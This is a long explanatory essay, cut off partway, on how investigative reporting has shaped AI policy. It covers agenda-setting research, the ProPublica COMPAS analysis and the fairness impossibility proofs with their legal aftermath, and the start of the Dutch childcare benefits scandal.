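# How investigative journalism has shaped which AI harms reach the policy agenda

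## How a news story can put a harm on the policy agenda

Investigative journalism uses documents, data or people with inside knowledge to reveal something that an organisation has kept from public view. Since 2016 reporters have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that learns patterns from data and uses them to score people, recognise faces or produce text and images. They have written about scores that judges see at sentencing, welfare systems that led to false accusations against families, arrests of the wrong person after a face match, and chatbots that reinforced a user's delusions. Lawmakers, regulators and companies acted on some of these harms and did little about others. A law may follow a story without being caused by it, because officials hear from many people besides journalists and sometimes the law was already coming.

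The *policy agenda* is the set of problems that officials are giving serious attention to at a given time. A problem can stay on the agenda for years without producing a rule. *Salience* is how prominent an issue is in news coverage or in people's minds. A harm to forty people can be more salient than a harm to forty thousand. A *frame* is the way a story defines what the problem is, who is to blame and what would count as a remedy. If a fraud-detection model wrongly flags thousands of parents, one reporter may present this as a software fault that better testing would fix, while another may use the same facts to present it as discrimination that belongs in court. *Agenda-setting* is the process by which attention from the media, the public or interest groups moves a problem onto the policy agenda.

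### What the news does to public attention

Communication researchers first used "agenda-setting" more narrowly, to mean the effect of news on what ordinary people consider important. Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw tested this idea in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political news in the papers, magazines and evening broadcasts that served the town. The emphasis the news gave to the main campaign issues correlated with the emphasis voters gave them at 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

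McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlation did not prove an agenda-setting effect, since it compared voters as a group with the news as a whole. Editors and voters may also have been reacting separately to the Vietnam War. One result does favour an agenda-setting effect. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the concerns of voters who leaned towards a candidate matched the news as a whole more closely than they matched that candidate's own coverage, which suggests that these voters were not just picking up their candidate's issues.

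Scores of studies have followed. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) judged the evidence mixed but supportive overall, especially for issues that most people don't experience directly, such as foreign policy and government scandal. The same is true of many AI harms. A person whom a court's model rates as dangerous, or a benefits office's model rates as a likely cheat, may never learn that a model was involved, and their neighbours are even less likely to. Most people therefore have little experience of their own to weigh against news coverage of these harms.

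The political scientist Gary King and his team ran an experiment with news outlets to test whether coverage causes changes in public conversation. According to Harvard Magazine's *How news outlets have the power to change conversation*, outlets such as *The Nation* and *The Chicago Reporter* ran stories on an agreed topic one week and avoided it the next, at intervals between October 2014 and March 2016, so that the team could compare public conversation in the two weeks. Their paper, *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), provides much better evidence of cause than a correlation would, though the title of a 2025 follow-up includes the word "limited".

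A committee may not be working on the issues that the public is talking about. In *A Failure to Communicate*, Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) pointed out that media scholars had mostly studied the public's agenda and policy scholars the policymakers' agenda, with too little exchange between the two groups. The policymakers' agenda is the one that matters for the history of AI rules.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is a widely used account of how the policy agenda forms. It describes three things that develop more or less independently in any government: problems, proposals and politics. Problems are conditions that people have come to think somebody should do something about, often because of an accident, a scandal or a bad statistic. Officials, academics and lobbyists work on proposals for years, often before anyone in power wants them. Politics includes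 elections, changes of minister and the national mood. Occasionally the three meet and open what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period in which a stalled proposal can become law.

A news story mainly affects which problems get attention. It can turn a condition that a few specialists knew about into something a minister has to answer questions on, but it rarely comes with a draft bill. The same story may therefore lead to a statute in a country where a civil servant has already drafted a text and a recent election has favoured it, and to nothing in a neighbouring country. When tracing a law back to an article, it helps to find the proposal behind the law and check when it was written.

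### Experiments around real investigations

From the early 1980s, a group of researchers around David Protess and Fay Lomax Cook studied investigative stories that journalists had told them about while the stories were still in preparation. This advance notice let them survey members of the public and policymakers before and after a story came out, so they could see whether views had changed. They also followed each story from the newsroom's first inquiries to whatever the authorities eventually did.

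*Media and agenda setting* (Cook, Tyler and colleagues, 1983) describes an experiment built around a single media report. Both the general public and government policymakers changed their views of how important the issue was. Policy changed too, but the shift in public opinion did not appear to have caused it. The policy change came out of collaboration between the journalists and government staff, which does not fit the usual picture, in which a reporter exposes a wrong, the public is furious and politicians give way.

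Public reactions varied from one investigation to the next. In *Crusading journalism*, Leff, Protess and Brooks (1986) surveyed 428 people in the Chicago area around the time of a five-part television series about repeatedly brutal police officers, broadcast in February 1983. The station had spent six months on the allegations. A version of the study published as a book chapter in 1990 reported a significant effect on people who had watched the series or heard about it. *The impact of investigative reporting on public opinion and policymaking* (Protess, Cook and colleagues, 1987) examined the next investigation, on toxic waste, and found only limited effects on the general public and more influence on policymakers.

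*The Journalism of Outrage* (Protess, Cook and colleagues, 1992) draws on six such investigations and interviews with more than 800 investigative journalists across the United States. It concludes that reporters and policymakers, usually seen as antagonists, often collaborate to set the agenda for reform. For example, a reporter might take the findings to a legislator's staff or an agency before publication, so that officials can have a hearing or an announcement ready when the story appears. The reporter can then report a result, and the officials get publicity for a reform they may have long wanted. This can happen without public outrage or even public attention.

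A fast official response to a story is weak evidence that public pressure forced it, because the reporter and officials may have arranged the timing before publication. Reporting can also start to influence officials weeks before publication, when the reporter first shows one of them the documents, so a comparison of events before and after publication would miss part of the journalist's effect.

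The findings may not fully apply to AI. The experiments took place four decades ago and covered a handful of investigations by journalists who were willing to give researchers access. The investigations dealt with subjects such as policing, where it was fairly obvious which official should act. When a California company's chatbot harms a user in Belgium, there may be no comparable official for a reporter to call.

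### News coverage of AI and the US Congress

A statistical study of attention to AI, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), compared three sets of US texts from January 2017 to December 2019: about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". It used keyword lists to sort the tweets and articles into frames, including innovation (growth and industry), ethics (issues such as bias, rights and safety) and competition (the contest with China). A tweet or article could fall under more than one frame.

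Schiff then counted messages by week and tested whether attention from one group rose with attention from another in the same week. Two rising series will look connected even if they are unrelated, so he used a time-series model (ARIMA, autoregressive integrated moving average) that accounts for trends and carry-over from week to week. When *Times* coverage of AI rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, members of Congress sent 0.87 more tweets about AI that week, a 13.1% increase over the average of 6.66. The table gives Schiff's estimates in both directions. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed, and researchers commonly require it to be below 0.05.

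| Frame | Change in Congress's messages when *Times* coverage rises | p-value | Change in *Times* coverage when Congress's messages rise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 13.1% | 0.024 | 8.5% | 0.010 |
| Ethics | 13.6% | 0.079 | 6.1% | 0.119 |
| Innovation | 18.0% | 0.012 | 9.0% | 0.003 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.736 | 1.2% | 0.740 |

Stories about harm belong mostly under ethics. There the estimated effect of *Times* coverage on Congress is 13.6%, no smaller than for AI as a whole, but it misses the 5% significance threshold. One likely reason is that members of Congress sent only about two tweets a week with an ethics keyword. Schiff leans towards something like the conclusion that Congress listens to the press and the public about AI only when the subject is economic growth, but the size of the ethics estimate gives reason to doubt this for the press. The keyword method also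 sorts long newspaper articles poorly. Of the 5,773 *Times* pieces, 5,170 counted as innovation and 3,921 as ethics, so many were both, and the weekly counts can hardly separate a week of exposés from a week of product launches.

Schiff's second model, a vector autoregression, predicts the attention of the public, Congress and the *Times* from what all three did in the preceding two weeks. The public's influence on Congress remained in this model. The influence of the *Times* was weaker and only borderline, with a margin of error that included zero.

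These results don't prove that coverage caused Congress to pay attention, and Schiff warns against reading them that way. A scandal or a striking new product can prompt reporters and legislators to respond in the same week, and the two-way model would record a link between them. Congress may also influence coverage, since *Times* coverage rose when Congress tweeted more. The study measured attention in tweets, which take little effort and are weak evidence that a member will hold a hearing. It also counted any article that mentioned artificial intelligence, investigative or not, but left out exposés of welfare "algorithms" that never used the phrase.

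In his descriptive results, the ethics frame grew from almost nothing to about half of what members of Congress tweeted on AI between 2017 and 2019, while among the public it rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Ordinary users of the hashtag therefore don't seem to have put ethics on Congress's agenda. Somebody else probably did, and reporters are only one possibility.

### Who else sets the agenda

Companies have an interest in which problems officials worry about. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of corporate capture in 100 news stories on AI regulation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* defines capture as what happens when regulators and other public bodies end up serving corporations instead of people. Seventy-five of the stories came from Reuters coverage around the negotiations on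 the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and 25 came from a collection that experts had assembled. The researchers checked the stories for 27 capture mechanisms, ranging from private meetings and jobs for former officials to publicity campaigns. They recorded 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the stories. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the stories and complaints about red tape in 15%.

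Those figures describe what the stories contained, not how often companies got their way, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. Labelling the stories also took a good deal of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two people who read each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Perhaps the most useful result is that lobbying appeared in 40% of the stories from the experts' collection but in only 3% of those from Reuters. The experts had looked for stories about capture, whereas Reuters was covering the day's events. If the Reuters stories are a fair sample of ordinary reporting, anyone who uses newspaper archives to trace the origins of an AI rule will miss most of the lobbying, even though they will find plenty of journalism.

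Influence is more visible at hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. It found that industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must stay ahead for the sake of American values. Senators adopted these ideas, sometimes without the witnesses' caveats. For example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that its tools might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

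Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry and puts the share at ten of sixteen. But her own appendix lists 21 witnesses, of whom eight come only from technology companies and three combine industry with academic or ethics work, so the share is closer to half. She groups passages by theme and quotes typical ones, which can't show that senators got their ideas from the witnesses, since Americans were hearing the same things everywhere in 2023. The appendix includes chief executives, professors, media lobbyists, a state official and former insiders, but it lists nobody as a person harmed by an AI system. Reporters who interview such people can bring senators accounts that these hearings did not.

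Academics also address the public directly through opinion pieces. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) collected 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. They take this as preliminary support for the view that scholars steer the Swedish debate more than parties do, though the counts don't measure whether the articles influenced anyone.

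Campaigners and lawyers also influence the policy agenda. In the United States, a coalition of consumer, labour, environmental and other groups launched a "People's AI Action Plan" to counter the White House's plan. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no reporter could obtain, and unlike a newspaper article, it obliges a judge to respond. Campaigners and lawyers compete with journalists for credit, but they are also journalists' sources. A campaigner may tip off a reporter, whose article brings a lawyer a client, and the lawyer's filing then gives the reporter another story. It is often impossible to separate their influence, though it may be possible to say who acted first.

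### Questions for each case

The fact that a law followed a news story is, by itself, weak evidence that the story led to the law. The first question in each case is who found the harm. Reporters sometimes did the analysis themselves and sometimes publicized existing findings from researchers, court files or affected families. Catalogues of AI incidents are little help in answering this question, because their compilers work mostly from news reports.

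A dataset that others can download and re-analyse, a leaked memo and one family's account can all be true but support different claims. The memo may prove what managers knew without showing how many people were harmed. The family's account may show that a harm is possible, but not that it is common.

It also matters who took the story up. When a named official or committee cites the article, there is a record worth tracing back to see whether a proposal already existed or the official had spoken to the reporter beforehand. The story may be followed by a *policy response*, which is any traceable official step, such as a public statement, an inquiry, a bill, a binding rule or enforcement. These steps differ widely in what they require and what they achieve. There may also be a *company response*, in which an AI developer or user changes a product, rule or contract without being ordered to.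 The company can usually reverse such a change just as easily.

The hardest question is what would probably have happened without the story. Nobody can observe this *counterfactual*, but there are clues. An inquiry may already have been open, or another newspaper may have been a week from publishing the same thing. A neighbouring country where the story caused no stir may have passed a similar law in the same year. Officials may have named the article as their reason at the time, which is stronger evidence than a tribute ten years later. The clues often leave open the possibility that something would have happened anyway, but later, or with the problem framed differently and someone else blamed.

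## ProPublica's 2016 analysis of the COMPAS reoffending score

A *risk score* is a number that a statistical model gives a person to predict an outcome, such as whether they will commit another crime. By 2016, American courts, jails and prisons were using dozens of these scores. One of the most common came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program that Northpointe sold to local and state governments. On 23 May 2016, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of the program. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The reporters did the analysis themselves and put their data online, so critics could reanalyse it.

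### What COMPAS was for

COMPAS rates a defendant from 1 to 10. The ratings draw on 137 questions, which either the defendant answers or staff fill in from criminal records. The questions cover, for example, whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take drugs, but none is about race.

Different places used the scores for different decisions. Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS in 2008 because its jail was overcrowded and it did not want to build another. Judges there saw the scores when they decided whom to release before trial. Wisconsin attached the scores to the reports that judges read before sentencing, although Tim Brennan, one of the program's inventors, later testified that he had not designed it for sentencing.

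Brennan gave that testimony in the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor and Zilly's lawyer had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, said they were about as bad as they could be, and imposed two years in state prison. After hearing Brennan, the judge cut the term to 18 months, which he said was probably what he would have given without COMPAS. This is very strong evidence that a score can lengthen a sentence, though it is only one case.

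Concern about these tools predated ProPublica's analysis. In 2014 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, warned that risk scores might be adding to racial disparities and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them, but it did not. The Associated Press and two other outlets ran articles on the subject in 2015. A 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had already reported a version of ProPublica's main finding. Among 532 men in a work-release programme, a rival tool wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men. ProPublica's reporters applied that study's test to a far larger group and a better-known product.

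### How the reporters tested the score

ProPublica's reporters chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their procedure. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

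ProPublica's reporters counted a person as having reoffended if a new offence led to an arrest within two years of the score. Traffic tickets and missed court dates did not count. They took the two-year limit from Northpointe's guide for users. Like Northpointe, they measured arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders of one race than of another, every comparison in this dispute is off by an unknown amount.

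COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The reporters treated medium and high together as a warning flag. For the 7,214 people they believed they could follow for two years, the results for Black and white defendants were these:

| | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 |
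| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model wrongly flagged. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). The *false negative rate* is the share of reoffenders who got a low score. It was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

ProPublica's finding also holds with a stricter threshold than a score of 5, which critics considered too low a bar for "risky". When ProPublica counted only the high scores as flags, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a wider gap in relative terms. Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap. Chouldechova found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants,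 and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

None of these figures measures how many people went to jail because of a score. The judge who handled most of Broward's release hearings told Angwin and colleagues that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. Angwin and colleagues found only a slight link between higher scores and longer detention before trial, and they noted that people with high scores may also be poorer and less able to pay a bond. The 45% figure is the error rate of a score that some judges read and others ignored, though readers could easily mistake it for the share of innocent people jailed because of the score.

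### Northpointe's reply and the impossibility proofs

Northpointe, later renamed equivant, rejected the charge of bias. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* summarises the company's argument that the reporters had chosen statistics that ignored differences in base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. In the Broward data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The company preferred a test called *predictive parity*, which requires a flag to be equally likely to be correct in every group. COMPAS came close to meeting it, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended.

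Using the same data, ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend COMPAS had flagged, while Northpointe calculated what share of the people COMPAS had flagged reoffended. A judge using the scores has good reason to want Northpointe's figure to be equal across races, since otherwise the same score would indicate a different likelihood of reoffending depending on the defendant's race. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's figure.

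One might hope for a better program that passes both tests. Chouldechova proved that no such program can exist if the base rates differ, apart from a perfect one. Her proof rests on an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, and p is the group's base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so predictive parity means PPV is the same in every group.

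In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 500 will reoffend. A model with a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 flags 60% of them, or 300. If its positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.6, those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are among the 500 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%.

Suppose a second group of 1,000 people has the same PPV (60%) and FNR (40%) but a base rate of 30%. Of the 300 people who will reoffend, the model flags 180. It flags 300 people in total, so 120 flags are wrong, which is 17% of the 700 people who will not reoffend. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

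The same equation shows that weak prediction makes the gap much wider. If the PPV were 0.9 instead of 0.6 and everything else stayed the same, the two false positive rates would be about 7% and 3%. The gap ProPublica found came partly from the different base rates and partly from a score that was often wrong.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions. The first is that among people given a 70% risk, 70% reoffend, whatever their group, and likewise for every other score. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate, and they can hold approximately only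 if one of those situations is approximately true. The result applies however the scores are produced, including by a panel of human experts.

The proofs do not settle which kind of fairness to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one. Chouldechova found that keeping PPV equal while lowering the Black false positive rate to match the white rate would mean missing around 70% of Black reoffenders. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to relax the requirement of equal PPV, for instance by setting a different cutoff for each group. A court that did so would flag some white defendants at scores that left Black defendants unflagged, and few judges would want to defend that in public.

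She also calculated how unequal error rates could affect sentences under a hypothetical rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum term and everyone else the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences equals the gap between the two terms multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the terms were a year apart, Broward's error rates would give Black defendants in this category sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than those of white defendants. A score can therefore pass Northpointe's test and still lead to heavier punishment for people in one group who will not reoffend. Northpointe's denial of bias was thus an incomplete answer to ProPublica, whose headline phrase, "biased against blacks", was also an incomplete account of the statistics.

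### The error in ProPublica's data

Nobody reported a serious mistake in the files until three years later, when Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates on which the defendants had received their scores. The reporters' criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had correctly removed the people scored after that date who did not reoffend, but it had kept the 998 who did, which inflated the proportion of reoffenders in the sample.

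Removing them lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein's corrected figures by race are below.

| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Flagged people who reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

ProPublica's central finding still holds after the mistake is corrected. The false positive rates cannot change, because they concern only people who did not reoffend, whom the mistake did not affect. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 reoffenders had much the same mix of low and high scores as the rest.

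Correcting the mistake lowers the positive predictive value (PPV), which measures how often a flag was right, from 61% to 52% overall. The error had therefore made COMPAS look better than it was. The racial gap in PPV also grows, from about four percentage points to about six, so Northpointe's claim of predictive parity holds somewhat less closely. Northpointe had reworked the same data for its rebuttal and missed the problem. An outsider could find it because ProPublica had published its files, and few newspaper investigations can be checked that way.

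### What it changed in research

The evidence of influence is strongest here. Kleinberg and colleagues opened their paper with the ProPublica report as their first example, and Chouldechova used ProPublica's data. Both proofs were circulating within about five months of the story. Chouldechova mentions another group that reached her conclusion at the same time. The mathematics is short, and somebody would surely have done it eventually, but three teams doing it at about the same time is good evidence that they had a common prompt.

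The files then became a standard test for new methods. Barenstein called them perhaps the most widely used dataset in the study of algorithmic fairness, the field that tries to define and reduce unfair treatment by automated decisions. Reporters had assembled them for one article from two years of one county's jail bookings, but computer scientists used them to test general ideas about justice. Researchers mostly used the files as published, including 998 people who should not have been in them.

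### What it changed in the courts

The leading American case on risk scores at sentencing was under way before ProPublica's story came out. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge had described as high risk based on his COMPAS score, argued that using the score violated his right to due process. According to Angwin and colleagues, the state supreme court had heard the case the month before publication, and Wisconsin had already stopped putting scores in sentencing reports while it awaited the ruling.

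In *State v. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges could consult COMPAS but could not treat it as decisive, and that Northpointe could keep its formula secret. It also required any report containing a score to carry a written warning about the tool's limits. One of these, according to MuckRock's *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools*, was the need to test the tool on the local population. The US Supreme Court declined to take the appeal.

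The required warning also includes a statement that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classes minority offenders as higher risk. The court cited ProPublica's analysis for this statement. Loomis had complained about the score's secrecy, its use of group data and its treatment of sex, but not about race. Without the article, the court would very probably have reached the same result, but the warning might well have left race out. The documented effect on the courts is therefore real but small, since judges must receive the caution but may disregard it.

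### What it changed in law

New York City acted first, in December 2017, when its council unanimously passed a bill creating a task force on the automated systems that city agencies use. The bill became law in January 2018 without the mayor's signature. ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms* reported that the sponsor, James Vacca, said the COMPAS investigation had inspired him. The newsroom was writing about its own influence, but Vacca was on record with his reason within days of the vote. The magazine CJR, covering an earlier hearing on the bill, also credited ProPublica with the best-known example of the problem, but described the example as predictive policing, which is a different kind of software.

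Vacca's first draft would have made agencies publish the source code of systems they used for policing, penalties and the targeting of services. The mayor's office objected on grounds of privacy and security, and the final text dropped the requirement. That text, New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018), called for recommendations from the task force and stated that they were not binding. It covered only agencies whose heads the mayor appoints, so it did not apply to state judges, even though a score used in court had inspired the law. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) delivered its report in November 2019.

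Idaho went further, though its law has a weaker connection to the story. In 2019 it became the first state to pass a law specifically on the transparency of pretrial risk tools, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Idaho Statutes*, current as of 2026, the public can inspect the data and documents behind a tool, defendants can see the calculations behind their own scores, and builders can no longer claim trade secret protection. The Wisconsin court had allowed such claims.

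The bill's Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, told Public News Service's *Bill Clamps Down on "Racially Biased" Algorithms Used in Trials* (2019) that studies had shown errors falling more heavily on African Americans, a description that closely resembles ProPublica's. *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment*, a report by the Boise television station KTVB, explained the bill by retelling the investigation at length. But in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, Chaney (2019) explained the bill's origins without mentioning ProPublica. He credited a law review article on trade secrets, a study of Kentucky's risk tool and a statement by civil rights groups. He acted in response to a local plan, involving the Idaho Supreme Court, to replace the right to bail with detention based on risk. He told MuckRock that no Idaho county used COMPAS.

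ProPublica may have influenced Chaney indirectly. More than 100 groups signed the civil rights statement in 2018, and *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) credits ProPublica with having "kickstarted a public debate" on the fairness of these tools. This influence is plausible, but nobody can prove it. The bail plan alone might have produced a bill much like his.

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke proposed the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019. It would have had the Federal Trade Commission require large companies to assess their automated decision systems for bias and other risks. Neither it nor the 2022 and 2023 versions passed. No clear documentary evidence links the bill to the COMPAS story. It would have imposed duties on companies but set no rules for judges.

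Congress expanded the use of criminal risk scores despite two and a half years of publicity about bias. The First Step Act of December 2018 ordered the Justice Department to build a tool that rates every federal prisoner's risk of reoffending. Prisoners with lower ratings can use credits from work and courses to leave prison earlier. The idea predates the investigation, in which Angwin and colleagues reported that a pending bill would mandate such tools in federal prisons.

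The Act does require the department to check each year for racial and other demographic disparities by comparing reoffending rates among prisoners in the same risk category. This check is close to Northpointe's test. A tool could pass it and still produce the unequal false positive rates that made ProPublica's story famous.

COMPAS stayed on the market as part of equivant's Northpointe Suite, and *Loomis* let Wisconsin judges consult it. The United States has no national register of the tools its courts use, so it is hard to say how many still rely on COMPAS.

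### Did the fairness frame leave out the larger question?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on algorithmic fairness, now thinks that the field took a wrong turn and that the COMPAS story helps explain why. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he asks whether it would be just to hold people in jail for crimes they might commit, even if the reporters had found no racial disparity. Many legal scholars doubt it, because such detention does not punish people for anything they have done. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge a score, and a technical tool can delay deeper reform. Narayanan argues that the comparison between races dominated the reporting, research and advocacy, at the expense of these other objections.

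The original article supports his view to a fair degree. It quotes a law professor who wanted the data behind every score to be open to challenge in court, and it discusses Northpointe's secrecy at length. But it accepts prediction in principle. The reporters wrote that the criminal justice system could be fairer if computers could predict reoffending accurately, and added, "The trick, of course, is to make sure the computer gets it right."

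New York's law fits his argument even better. It called for a way to give people explanations of automated decisions, whether or not there was discrimination. But the task force had to propose a remedy for people harmed by a system only if that system disproportionately affected a protected group. That clause would not have covered a tool that harmed everyone equally.

Idaho fits Narayanan's argument less well. Chaney compared risk scores to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for future crimes, and complained to KTVB about punishing people for "crimes they haven't committed yet", which is the objection Narayanan thinks the fairness frame pushed aside. Chaney also considered a ban but decided it would go a bit too far. His first draft did rest on fairness, barring the use of any tool unless validation showed it to be "free of bias". The Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment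 to H.B. No. 118* (2019) replaced that text with transparency duties.

Accounts differ slightly on why Idaho dropped the fairness clause. Chaney wrote that the tools' users more or less admitted the tools could not pass. MuckRock reported that the committee struggled with how to test for bias at all. Both accounts are plausible, because the impossibility proofs show that when base rates are unequal, an imperfect tool will fail at least one reasonable test. Idaho replaced the clause with rights of inspection and challenge, which are among the protections Narayanan says the frame neglects.

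The civil rights groups complicate his account in another way. Racial disparity was their main concern, and it led them to reject prediction and say that courts should not use pretrial risk tools at all.

Few legislators followed them. A specialist at the National Conference of State Legislatures told MuckRock in 2019 that she had never seen state legislation "moving against risk assessment". Narayanan's description of the outcome is therefore mostly right, but blaming the racial frame for it is too quick. Lawmakers wanted these tools for reasons unrelated to press coverage. Jails were full, and cash bail kept poor people in them. New Jersey cut its pretrial jail population by 20% in 2017, the first year it reduced cash bail and relied on a risk tool. Reporters who attacked prediction itself would have had to persuade legislators to give up that kind of reduction, and statehouses had no sizeable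 movement against the tools for the racial frame to displace.

His complaint about missing procedural protections is stronger, and it applies even more to welfare-fraud scores, because the state often demanded people's money without first giving them a hearing.

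## Automated welfare decisions in the Netherlands and Australia

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority and the Australian benefits agency both used software to find people who might have received too much public money. Both demanded repayment from large numbers of people who owed little or nothing. Reporters helped expose the two schemes, and both scandals reached the top of government. The Dutch model was trained on past cases to flag suspicious applications, which it passed to a civil servant. The Australian program estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing their yearly income by 26.

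### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state covers part of the cost of childcare, from a third for high earners to as much as 96% for poor families. It pays in advance and settles up later, so a family that loses its entitlement can suddenly owe tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how harshly the tax authority, which runs the benefit, applied the rules. It could reclaim everything it had paid because of a missing signature on a childcare contract. Poorer parents often owed more because they had received more. If the authority had labelled a parent a fraudster and wanted back more than €3,000, it also assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, which barred the parent from repaying in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

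The press took up the affair fairly late. By the time the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, the lawyer Eva González Pérez had been representing parents in court for several years. The affair became national news after Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws took it up in 2018. Two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt of the governing Christian Democrats and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party, pressed ministers for documents, and the answers gave the reporters more to publish. Protess and colleagues had found the same kind of collaboration between journalists and politicians in the United States, except that Omtzigt was working against ministers in a government that included his own party.

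The junior finance minister resigned in December 2019. A parliamentary committee appointed in July 2020 held hearings and published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, on 17 December 2020. The whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. An election was already due two months later, so ministers gave up less by resigning than they might have, and Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the vote.

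Parents were still waiting for redress a year after the Ombudsman's criticism, which suggests that official criticism alone would not have brought down the cabinet. But the reporters, the MPs and the lawyer all used one another's material, so it is impossible to say whose work the outcome depended on.

### When the risk model entered the story

Early coverage was largely about how officials had treated families. The model came to public attention in July 2020, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported on the tax authority's use of applicants' nationality. Amnesty International based much of its account on that investigation.

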